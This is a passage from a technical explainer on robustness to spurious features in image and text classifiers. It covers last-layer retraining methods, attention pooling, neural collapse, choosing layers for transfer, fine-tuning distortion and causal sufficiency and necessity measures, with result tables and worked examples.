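DFR has an advantage over Group DRO in this comparison because it fits the head to validation images that Group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also fitted the head to a balanced subset of the training images. In a third version, they trained the features without the smallest groups and used the examples from those groups only to fit the head.

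| Examples used for the new head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training examples | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training examples, with the smallest groups new to the network | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Memorisation probably explains the weaker results in the second row. A network that has fitted its few waterbirds on land can represent them by details that new ones don't share, so a last layer retrained on those same images learns to use the wrong directions. The third row supports this explanation. Leaving the smallest groups out of the data used to train the features improved the result by more than eight points on CelebA and CivilComments, even though that data was less varied. It made no real difference on Waterbirds.

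The third row is also strong evidence that the old head caused the low worst-group accuracy. Before retraining, the Waterbirds network trained without any minority-group examples had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%. Retraining only the head raised this to 89.9%.

Retraining more of the network on the balanced validation images didn't improve the results further. Kirichenko and colleagues got 90.7% on Waterbirds when they reset the last few convolutional layers as well as the head. When they reset every layer, they got 35.6%, since a few hundred images are too few to train a whole network to recognise birds.

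### Does robust training improve the features?

Group DRO changes the features and the head together, so its high accuracy could come from either. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, replacing the head raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for the network with standard training, and changed it from 90.6% to 90.0% for the Group DRO network.

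The same pattern held on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. Once every network had a new head, no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two points. A new head did not improve the best Group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the test photographs come from later years than the training ones. Group DRO had evidently trained a good head already, and most of its benefit came from that head.

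Training settings that seem to make a network more robust can also mainly affect the last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained and the highest afterward. Choosing a network by its worst-group accuracy before retraining would therefore have ruled out the one with the best features.

The choice of network and pretraining data mattered much more. Across 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k and then on the usual 1,000 classes, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

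However, these experiments started from pretrained networks, which may have left little for the training method to improve. In tests by Izmailov and colleagues, a ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k scored 94.0% on Waterbirds with a new head and no other training on the dataset, and 94.3% after training on it. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

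There is some evidence that training methods matter more without pretraining. Chew and Wang trained networks from random weights on Spuco-Animals, which has two classes of bird and two of dog, each with a typical background. Retraining the last layer gave better results when they added a penalty on large scores, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to counter gradient starvation, so the features were part of the problem on that dataset.

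### Managing with fewer group labels

DFR needs someone to identify the spurious feature and label a few hundred examples from each group. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own mistakes instead. They train on 80% of the training set, then fit a new head to the other 20%. Each example in that 20% gets a weight

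$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the old head gave to the correct class. The factor $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours badly predicted examples. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 42 times as much as one of the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. A second penalty keeps the new head close to the old one, so that it doesn't sacrifice the large groups.

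The old head does badly on the groups where the spurious feature misleads it, so those groups get more weight without anyone labelling them. On Waterbirds, where the two smallest groups make up 5% of the training set, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. This works only on held-out images, because after long training the old head classifies almost every training image correctly.

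Qiu and colleagues report the best results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that train without group labels, although they used group labels on validation data to choose $\gamma$ and the strength of the second penalty. The method can't distinguish unusual examples from mislabelled ones, since both have a low $\hat p$, so it also gives high weights to the mislabelled landbirds in Waterbirds.

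LaBonte and colleagues tested whether balancing the classes is enough. They also tried adjusting the head on held-out examples where the final network disagrees with a copy saved early in training. This method needs class labels only for those examples, and as few as 20 can suffice.

| Data for the new head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |
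| Balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% |

The 92.6% result on Waterbirds is misleading. Half the birds of each type in the validation set already appear on each background, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

On CelebA, a better test, retraining on balanced classes did 13 points worse than retraining on balanced groups, probably because gender is still a useful cue for the new head after the classes are balanced. In the CelebA validation set, 94% of blond people are women, while the others are about half women and half men. When the two classes have equal weight, predicting blond for every woman and not blond for every man is right about 72% of the time. On MultiNLI, the classes are already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing.

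The disagreement method comes close to DFR on three of the datasets and within about three points of it on CelebA. Like Qiu and colleagues' method, it relies on a small set with group labels to choose its settings, which class balancing doesn't need. LaBonte and colleagues found that training on part of the training data and fitting a class-balanced head to the rest could raise worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points compared with class-balanced training on all the data. They have no explanation for this, though the results on held-out images suggest that memorisation plays a part.

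### What a new head leaves behind

In the skin-lesion example above, a new head improved performance on the worst group but still responded to the spurious feature. Le and colleagues found that 96% of the weights in that head were zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the units with zero weight responded to the coloured patches or the edges of the picture. Some units with large weights responded only to the lesion, but others were the mixed lesion-and-patch units described earlier. Heatmaps for the whole classifier still highlighted the patch in some images.

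Le and colleagues caution that heatmaps may be inaccurate and that one medical dataset can't support a general conclusion. Their accuracies by group are more informative. With the new head, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one, both for benign lesions (95.8% versus 77.7%) and for malignant ones. The head therefore doesn't simply treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

The way the researchers balanced the data may explain this. The 60 malignant validation images with patches had their patches pasted in, like those in the test set. A head fitted to these images could learn that real patches go with benign lesions and pasted ones with malignant lesions. Balancing the groups only removes the correlation between the label and the recorded feature, here the presence of a patch. Details such as how the patch looks can still predict the label.

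With texture, the features themselves seem to limit what a new last layer can do. Researchers test whether a network relies on texture by showing it pictures that have the shape of one object and the texture of another. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new head on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on the same images reached 81.4%. The new head had about 1.2 million images to learn from, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. The new head also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

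### Replacing average pooling with attention

Chew and Wang argue that a new head falls short because average pooling has already mixed core and spurious features within each unit. Their alternative, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the pooling step and leaves the convolutional layers frozen. Average pooling gives every location in a filter's grid the same weight. DAR instead computes

$$h_j = \sum_{\text{locations } \ell} a_{j\ell}\,A_{j\ell}$$

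where $A_{j\ell}$ is the response of filter $j$ at location $\ell$ and the weight $a_{j\ell}$ depends on the image. The weights come from attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different tokens:

1. The module stores several learned vectors, called queries.
2. It compares each query with the list of filter responses at each location, which gives every location a score.
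3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the module takes the weighted sum over locations.
4. It repeats this with the results as new queries, so the second round of scores can depend on what the first found in the image.
5. It averages the results over the queries and passes them to the head.

For example, suppose the filter described earlier responds equally strongly to a duck's bill at one of 49 locations and to ripples at another. Average pooling gives both locations a weight of 1/49. If a query gives the bill's location a score of 6 and every other location a score of 0, the weights are 0.89 for the bill and 0.002 for the ripples, so the ripples have almost no effect on the unit's value. The actual module also multiplies the responses by learned matrices, so its outputs are new combinations of the filters as well as new averages over locations.

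Chew and Wang train DAR by fitting the attention module and a new head together on 1,000 balanced images. The table shows minority-group accuracy, which they define as the average over all test images where the spurious feature doesn't match the label.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | DAR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
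| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |

Spawrious consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds in different landscapes. In UrbanCars, the task is to classify the type of car, and the two spurious features are the background and another object in the scene. DAR beat DFR on all six datasets, but by only 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.3 points over three runs. On Waterbirds, Group DRO did better than both, and so did discarding training images until the groups were balanced, which gave 75.1%.

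DAR is also much more flexible than a linear head. It adds about 2.1 million parameters to a ResNet-18 if its two rounds of attention have separate weights. To check whether flexibility alone explains the gains, Chew and Wang retrained the last convolutional layer together with the head, which by their count involves even more parameters. On Spuco-Animals, this did only modestly better than DFR and worse than DAR, so choosing between locations seems to help in itself.

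### When mixed units limit a linear head

A linear head can cancel a spurious feature that every unit carries, as in the example of the units $c+s$ and $c-s$, so the gains aren't evidence that mixing by itself makes a linear head fail. At least three kinds of mixing can still cause problems.

The core and spurious features may lie along nearly the same direction. The weights of −9 and 10 that recover $c$ from the earlier units $c+s$ and $c+0.9s$ amplify noise. DFR's penalty also discourages these weights because their absolute values add up to 19, while $c+s$ and $c-s$ need weights that add up to only 1. A head trained with a strong penalty will use smaller weights and keep some of the spurious feature.

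The spurious feature may also vary in many ways. Backgrounds differ in colour, texture and layout, and each of these may have its own direction. If

$$h = a\,c + b_1 s_1 + \dots + b_r s_r$$

then the head has to find weights with $w\cdot b_k = 0$ for every $k$ while keeping $w\cdot a$ different from zero. Such weights exist unless $a$ is itself a combination of the $b_k$. But the head must estimate all these directions from the balanced images, and 1,000 images may be too few. In Chew and Wang's version of Dominoes, the spurious half shows ten different digits in many people's handwriting.

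Finally, one feature can mask another. Let $p$ be 1 when a photograph shows a patch and 0 otherwise, and suppose a unit computes

$$h = (1-p)\,c + p$$

When a patch is present, the unit's value is 1 whatever the lesion looks like. No linear combination of this unit and a patch detector can recover $c$ for those photographs, so the head has to use other units. The lesion-and-patch units of Le and colleagues could be of this kind. The heatmaps don't show whether they are, because a strong response to the patch can make an unchanged response to the lesion look faint.

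Average pooling only adds up responses, so it can cause the first two problems but not masking. Core and spurious features can also overlap in the image without necessarily causing any of the three. Kirichenko and colleagues coloured digits, which put both features in the same pixels, and matched the colour to the class in 95% of training images. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.8%, and a new head raised it to 91.6%. A network trained on digits with random colours got 94.5%.

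That result suggests that DAR may have failed to beat DFR on coloured digits partly because DFR leaves little room for improvement on that task. Chew and Wang attribute the failure to the complete overlap, which leaves attention no separate locations to choose between.

Fitting the linear head to increasing numbers of balanced images could distinguish between these explanations. If the head eventually performed as well as DAR, the problem would be too little data for estimating the right directions. If its performance levelled off below DAR's, pooling would have removed information that a linear head can't recover.

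### Why the Waterbirds figures differ so much

Chew and Wang report 73.3% for DFR on Waterbirds, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9%. The two experiments share little besides the dataset's name, so the gap doesn't show a failure to replicate.

| | Kirichenko and colleagues | Chew and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Starting weights | ImageNet | Random |
| Training images | 4,795 | 9,472 |
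| Waterbirds in the training set | 23% | 50% |
| Images for the new head | 532 per draw | 1,000 |
| Measure | Worst of the four groups | Average over the minority groups |
| Accuracy with DFR | 92.9% | 73.3% |

The difference in measures can't explain the gap. Average accuracy over groups is never lower than the worst group's accuracy, so Chew and Wang's worst-group accuracy must be 73.3% or less. Their larger training set should also have raised their accuracy.

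Pretraining is the most likely cause. Without it, Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR result was 39 points lower, and standard training alone had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.9%. By comparison, Chew and Wang gained 1.3 points on this dataset by replacing average pooling with attention. They report that DAR kept its advantage over DFR when they started from pretrained weights, so the two improvements can be combined. But for ordinary photographs, someone with a limited budget should look for a better pretrained network before changing the pooling.

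## Choosing a layer and a training loss for a new task

A new head can only use information that the top layer still contains. This was rarely a problem on Waterbirds, where the new head predicted the same labels as the old one. But a new task may depend on properties that weren't needed to predict the original labels, and the top layer may have dropped these even if the original training data had no spurious features.

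Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and its user then wants to predict coat colour. If colour doesn't help separate the species, the top layer can discard it without increasing the loss. After long training, the top layer can lose nearly all the differences between animals of the same species.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had reached almost perfect accuracy on the training set. The loss continued to fall, and four things happened in the top layer and the head:

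1. The features of each class shrank towards that class's mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and spread out evenly. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them approached $-1/(C-1)$.
3. Each row of $W$ came to point in the same direction as the mean of its class.
4. The network's decision became the same as picking the class with the nearest mean.

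Together these make up neural collapse. With two classes the cosine is −1, so the two means point in opposite directions. With ten classes it is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 classes the means are almost at right angles. To track the shrinkage, Papyan and colleagues computed

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. The value falls towards 0 as the classes collapse.

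The log-loss favours collapse because it keeps falling as the margins grow. If the features and weights are limited in size, the margins are largest when every example of a class is in the same, best position. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites a proof of this for a simplified model in which training can place each feature vector anywhere.

Papyan and colleagues found the pattern in three network designs on seven datasets. Between the point of near-perfect training accuracy and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 points. Someone who monitors only the original task therefore has little reason to stop early. Papyan and colleagues trained without augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images), whereas most downloaded ImageNet networks were trained with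 it.

### What the cat-or-dog network loses

If the collapse is complete, a black dog and a white dog have exactly the same top-layer features, so no classifier fitted to those features, linear or not, can tell them apart. A probe for colour may still seem to work if colour is correlated with species, so this test also needs balanced data.

Partial collapse is harder to judge. Let $y$ be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, let $k$ be +1 for dark coats and −1 for light ones, and take two units:

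$$h_1 = y + 0.01\,k, \qquad h_2 = y$$

The head $100\,(h_1 - h_2)$ recovers the colour exactly, even though each species forms a very tight cluster. But it also multiplies independent noise in the two units by about 141. If the noise in each unit has a standard deviation of 0.01, the head gets the colour right about 76% of the time, and at 0.1 this falls to 53%. Whether colour can still be recovered therefore depends on how large its contribution is compared with the other variation inside each cluster, not on the size of the clusters alone.

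Collapse on the training images also may not extend to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It also describes several settings where more collapse on the training set is associated with lower accuracy, both on new images from the same source and on new tasks.

In theory, collapse can also help transfer. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the subject, reports that Galanti and colleagues showed this for networks that have learned enough classes, with enough examples of each, when the new classes come from the same distribution as the old ones. If 500 kinds of animal each form a tight cluster, a new kind may well do so too, and a few labelled examples would be enough to locate it. The review warns that the bound on the error can be very loose. The argument also wouldn't apply to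 coat colour, which divides each old class instead of adding a new one.

### Better classifiers with worse features

The choice of loss affects how much of this within-class variation survives. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen top layers for eight other datasets. They measured class separation as

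$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average cosine distance within classes}}{\text{average cosine distance overall}}$$

which is 1 when all the examples of a class have features pointing in the same direction. The table shows five of the losses, with accuracies on Stanford Cars (models of car) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds of cat and dog).

| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
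|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual log-loss) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 91.4% |

Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. The sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax scores a class by the cosine between the features and that class's weights, divided by a temperature setting. Compared with the usual loss, cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher on ImageNet but almost 24 points lower on Cars.

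Changing only the temperature gives a cleaner test. As Kornblith and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.236 to 0.770 and accuracy on Cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% at a temperature of 0.04 and was still 77.6% at 0.08. Beyond 0.04, the extra separation reduced transfer accuracy without improving ImageNet accuracy.

Pets is an exception because 25 of its 37 breeds are ImageNet classes, so the new task mostly requires distinctions that the network has already learned. Networks with greater class separation also did better when Kornblith and colleagues refitted a head for ImageNet itself on 40,000 images. This helps explain the results on the other datasets, since the features of these networks suit the original classes and little else.

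The ordinary softmax network is far from collapsed, with a separation of 0.349. Its separation peaked early in training and then fell, whereas Papyan and colleagues measured a steady collapse. Complete collapse is therefore a limiting case for a downloaded ImageNet ResNet-50, one that shows the direction of the problem.

People who train their own networks can counter the collapse directly. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, scale each feature vector $z_n$ in a batch of $N$ images to length 1 and add this penalty to the loss:

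$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log\,\min_{i\neq n}\lVert z_n - z_i\rVert$$

The penalty becomes very large if two images have almost the same features, so the examples of a class can't all shrink to a point. This also makes it harder to notice an input that belongs to no known class, because tight clusters make such inputs stand out. Across the layers of one network, collapse correlated at 0.77 with success at detecting these inputs and at −0.60 with transfer. The design therefore puts an extra module, which is encouraged to collapse, between the penalised layer and the head. Features for new tasks come from below that module, so they are not strictly top-layer features.

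### How transfer changes with depth

Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had similar representations until about the last third of the network. An earlier layer may therefore keep information that the top layer has lost.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves. They trained an eight-layer network on one half, froze its first $n$ layers, and trained new layers above them on the other half. When $n$ is 7, only the head is new, as in the standard use of top-layer features. As a control, they also trained the new layers on the same half as the frozen ones.

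The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Beyond them, accuracy fell for two reasons. In the middle layers, much of the drop also appeared in the control, because freezing had separated layers that worked only in combination. At layers 6 and 7, the control had nearly recovered but the transferred features had not, mainly because they were specialised to the old classes. Transfer was worse still between man-made and natural objects.

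*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) fitted a linear probe at every layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the final accuracy. The remaining layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, mostly compressed the features, until they varied appreciably in only about as many directions as there were classes. The paper then fitted probes for ten classes from another dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell inside the tunnel, and in most experiments the best layer was the last one before the tunnel.

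This finding depends heavily on the small datasets. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares the top layer's accuracy on new datasets with the best layer's in 64 networks trained under varied conditions. The top layer's accuracy was less than 80% of the best layer's in 39 networks, and at least 95% of it in only four. Augmentation raised the average percentage from 64% to 78%. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, using more classes also shortened the tunnel, while adding images per class had little effect.

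Of the eight downloaded ImageNet networks in the study, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. For the cat-or-dog network, the results suggest training on breeds instead of species, since finer labels make it keep more of the differences between animals.

### Language models and newer vision models

The last layer of a language model is often a poor choice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models as features for 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. Average improvements ranged from 2% to 16%. A likely reason is that the last layers of most such models specialise in predicting the next word, which is only loosely related to properties like a document's topic.

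Four of the five vision transformers tested improved all the way to the last layer. But the tests used ImageNet, which resembles the original training data of many such models. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) probed an ImageNet-trained transformer on other datasets and found that its final layers did worse the more a dataset differed from ImageNet.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with more than 144,000 linear probes. It also covers features from inside a transformer's blocks. Each block contains a small feedforward network with a hidden layer, and in vision models that layer's activations were the best features more often than those from any other part of the block. The table gives averages over 18 image datasets for models of equal size, with gains in percentage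 points.

| Model | Output of the last block | Gain from its feedforward activations | Gain from the best place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (trained on labels) | 66.0% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 78.0% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3 (self-supervised) | 79.8% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| AIMv2 (predicts image patches in order) | 79.4% | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The last column is an upper bound, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best place for each dataset by its test accuracy. The feedforward activations are also usually longer vectors than the block's output, so part of their advantage may come from giving the probe more inputs. The gains were largest on unfamiliar data. DINOv3 gained nothing on photographs of flowers but up to 7 points on Quickdraw, a set of simple sketches.

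Changing the model mattered much more than changing the layer. Self-supervised models learn without labels, so they have no classes to collapse. The DINO models, for example, learn to give matching outputs for differently altered versions of the same image. They can still lose information. If the alterations include random colour changes, as they often do, training discourages the network from encoding coat colour. The models in the table also differ in their training data, and some of the easier test sets probably overlap with it, so the absence of labels can't explain the whole gap between ViT and DINOv3.

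Still, frozen features have clearly improved. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 95.0% on Stanford Cars for a linear classifier on its largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned ResNet-50s of Kornblith and colleagues reached about 91%. But no model is best at everything. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) tested medium-sized models on several tasks. DINOv3 scored 82.0% at identifying types of aircraft and SigLIP2, which learns from captioned images, scored 62.8%, but SigLIP2 was slightly ahead at identifying kinds of place. Models trained on captions can also have better features below the top layer, as *Perception Encoder* (2025) found for one such model.

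### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning can restore what the top layer has dropped, because it changes the layers below. Kornblith and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on Cars from 15.3% to 91.4% even for the squared-error network. It also helps when data are plentiful. Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned transferred networks on about 645,000 images and gained 1.6 points on average over training from scratch.

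*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe on inputs that differ greatly from the new training data. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like those in the training set more than the features of other inputs, so a single head no longer fits both.

For example, suppose a network has one feature, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ after the original training, and its head predicts $v\,h$. The correct answer for the new task is $x_1 + x_2$, but $x_2$ is 0 in all the new training examples. A linear probe trained on these examples learns $v = 1$, which gives the correct answer for every input.

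Now we fine-tune all the weights, starting with a new head at $v = 0$. Small gradient steps raise $v$ and $b_1$ together and keep $b_1^2 - v^2$ equal to 1. Training stops when $v\,b_1 = 1$, at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The weight $b_2$ never changes, because $x_2$ is always 0. The network fits the training data perfectly, but for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

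The paper's remedy is to fit the head first and then fine-tune from there. In the example, training would start at $v = 1$ with no error, so the weights would not change. Real features rarely fit the new task perfectly, so fine-tuning can still distort them, but in the paper's experiments fitting the head first improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### A procedure for a new task

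These steps go from cheap to expensive, and there is no need to continue once the accuracy is good enough.

1. Fit a linear classifier to the top layer, using a small labelled sample of the new task. This takes one pass through the network.
2. Save the activations at several depths during the same pass and fit a classifier to each. For a language model, about 60% of the way up is a good first guess, since a fixed choice at that depth recovered 86% of the possible gain for Odonnat and colleagues. For a vision transformer, try the feedforward activations of the last block.
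3. Repeat the comparison with another pretrained model, including a self-supervised one. This costs another pass through a possibly larger network.
4. Combine layers. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, select useful features from all the layers and fit one head to them. On a benchmark of varied visual tasks this matched fine-tuning on average, at a hundredth of the training and storage cost or less.
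5. Fine-tune, starting from the fitted head. This needs more computation and usually more labels, and every task then requires its own copy of the weights.

Small validation sets make the second step unreliable. With 200 validation images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, as large as many of the gains from changing layer. With 2,000 images it is 0.9 points. The chosen layer's final accuracy needs to be measured on images not used to choose it. If an earlier layer does much better than the top layer, that is evidence that the top layer has lost useful information or made it hard to extract. If every layer does badly, the network may never have learned the property, and changing layers won't help.

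The sample should come from the conditions in which people will use the classifier. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer was earlier in the network when the test images were more severely corrupted, so a layer chosen on clean images may be too deep for corrupted ones. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) points out that labelled data from the conditions of use are often unavailable, and it combines layers instead of selecting one. Earlier layers may bring back spurious features that the top layer had suppressed, so it is worth repeating the tests by group.

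Only people who train the original network themselves can change the training loss. The evidence favours training with the ordinary softmax loss, augmentation and fine-grained labels, and choosing between candidate networks by their accuracy on a transfer task.

The top layer is the right choice when the new classes match the old ones or overlap heavily with them, as on Pets. It is also a good default for ordinary photographs with a strong pretrained model. On CIFAR-10, Flowers and Pets, the best features from anywhere in DINOv3 scored at most 0.1 points higher than the output of its last block.

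## Learning features that are necessary and sufficient causes of the label

The choice of layer and loss affects how much information the features retain, but it doesn't separate core features from spurious ones. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Wang and Jordan propose instead to learn features that would change the label if someone changed them. Adding a dog's face to a picture would make people label it "dog", but adding grass would not. Their algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, is designed to learn such features from a single ordinary dataset, without labels for the spurious feature.

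### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written $do(Z=z)$, changes the input so that a feature $Z$ takes the value $z$. Suppose half of all pictures show grass, and dogs appear in 80% of the pictures with grass and 20% of those without. Then $P(\text{dog}\mid\text{grass})$ is 0.8. Pasting grass into every picture would not change which ones contain dogs, so $P(\text{dog}\mid do(\text{grass}))$ would be 0.5, the overall share of pictures with dogs.

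The counterfactual $Y(Z=z)$ is the label that a single picture would have had if its feature $Z$ had taken the value $z$. The data contain each picture's label either with the feature or without it, but not both.

A feature can be changed in many ways. For example, an editor could remove a dog's face from a picture by erasing the dog or turning its head away. Wang and Jordan average over these possibilities. They assume that a hidden common cause $C$, such as the overall design of the picture, makes the pixels correlated. An intervention keeps $C$ fixed and draws a new picture from those that $C$ could have produced and that have the required feature.

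The result therefore depends on which pictures are common. If most dog pictures without a visible face show a dog looking away, people will still label them "dog", so the face isn't necessary for the label. The face is necessary in a dataset where every picture without a dog's face shows no dog. Because of this, Wang and Jordan warn that a feature with a high causal score won't necessarily predict better on new data.

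### Sufficiency and necessity

The probability of sufficiency (PS) considers images that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the probability that such an image would get the label if it had the feature:

$$\text{PS} = P\bigl(Y(Z=z)=y \mid Z\neq z,\ Y\neq y\bigr)$$

This is Wang and Jordan's measure of non-spuriousness. Grass has a low PS for the label "dog" however often the two appear together.

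The probability of necessity (PN) considers images that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that such an image would lose the label without the feature:

$$\text{PN} = P\bigl(Y(Z\neq z)\neq y \mid Z=z,\ Y=y\bigr)$$

They use PN to measure efficiency. A representation is efficient if it has no redundant parts. A feature that is on only when a picture shows both a dog's face and four legs is inefficient, because removing one leg turns it off even though the picture still shows a dog.

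The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the label follows the feature in both directions:

$$\text{PNS} = P\bigl(Y(Z=z)=y,\ Y(Z\neq z)\neq y\bigr)$$

The PNS equals PN times the share of images with both the feature and the label, plus PS times the share with neither. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a cat's legs are the feature used to tell cats from foxes. Half of the images show a cat with its legs visible, a quarter show a cat with its legs hidden, and a quarter show a fox. Adding a cat's legs always produces the label "cat", so PS is 1. Removing them changes the label only half the time, so PN is 0.5. The PNS is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.5.

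For a representation with several dimensions, Wang and Jordan also define a conditional version, which changes one dimension and holds the others fixed. A dimension that is a slightly noisy copy of another scores low on this version, because it adds nothing once the other is known.

### A lower bound on the PNS

Since nobody observes both counterfactuals for the same image, data usually can't determine these probabilities exactly. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) makes this point about PN and PS, for which one can in general find only a range. Wang and Jordan therefore use a lower bound on the PNS:

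$$\text{PNS} \ \ge\ P(y\mid do(Z=z)) - P(y\mid do(Z\neq z))$$

The bound follows from dividing the images into four kinds: those that always get the label $y$, those that never get it, those that get it only with the feature, and those that get it only without the feature. The PNS is the share that get it only with the feature. The first probability in the bound is the PNS plus the share that always get the label. The second is the share that get it only without the feature plus the share that always get it. Their difference is the PNS minus the share that get the label only without the feature, so it can't exceed the PNS. If no images get the label only without the feature, a condition called monotonicity, the bound is exact.

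In Wang and Jordan's simulation, a binary feature $Z_1$ is on in 40% of examples, and the label $Y_1$ copies it, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. The researchers vary how closely a second feature, $Z_2$, agrees with $Z_1$, but $Z_2$ has no effect on $Y_1$. The label is positive 80% of the time when $Z_1$ is turned on and 20% of the time when it is turned off, so the bound for $Z_1$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With $Z_1$ fixed, changing $Z_2$ doesn't change the probability of a positive label, so the bound for $Z_2$ is 0.

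The true PNS of $Z_1$ is 0.8. Monotonicity fails because the label does the opposite of the feature in the 20% of examples where it is flipped. But $Z_1$ and $Y_1$ would have the same joint distribution if the label followed $Z_1$ in 60% of examples, was always positive in 20% and was always negative in 20%. The PNS would then be 0.6, so it can't be determined from data on $Z_1$ and $Y_1$, however large the sample.

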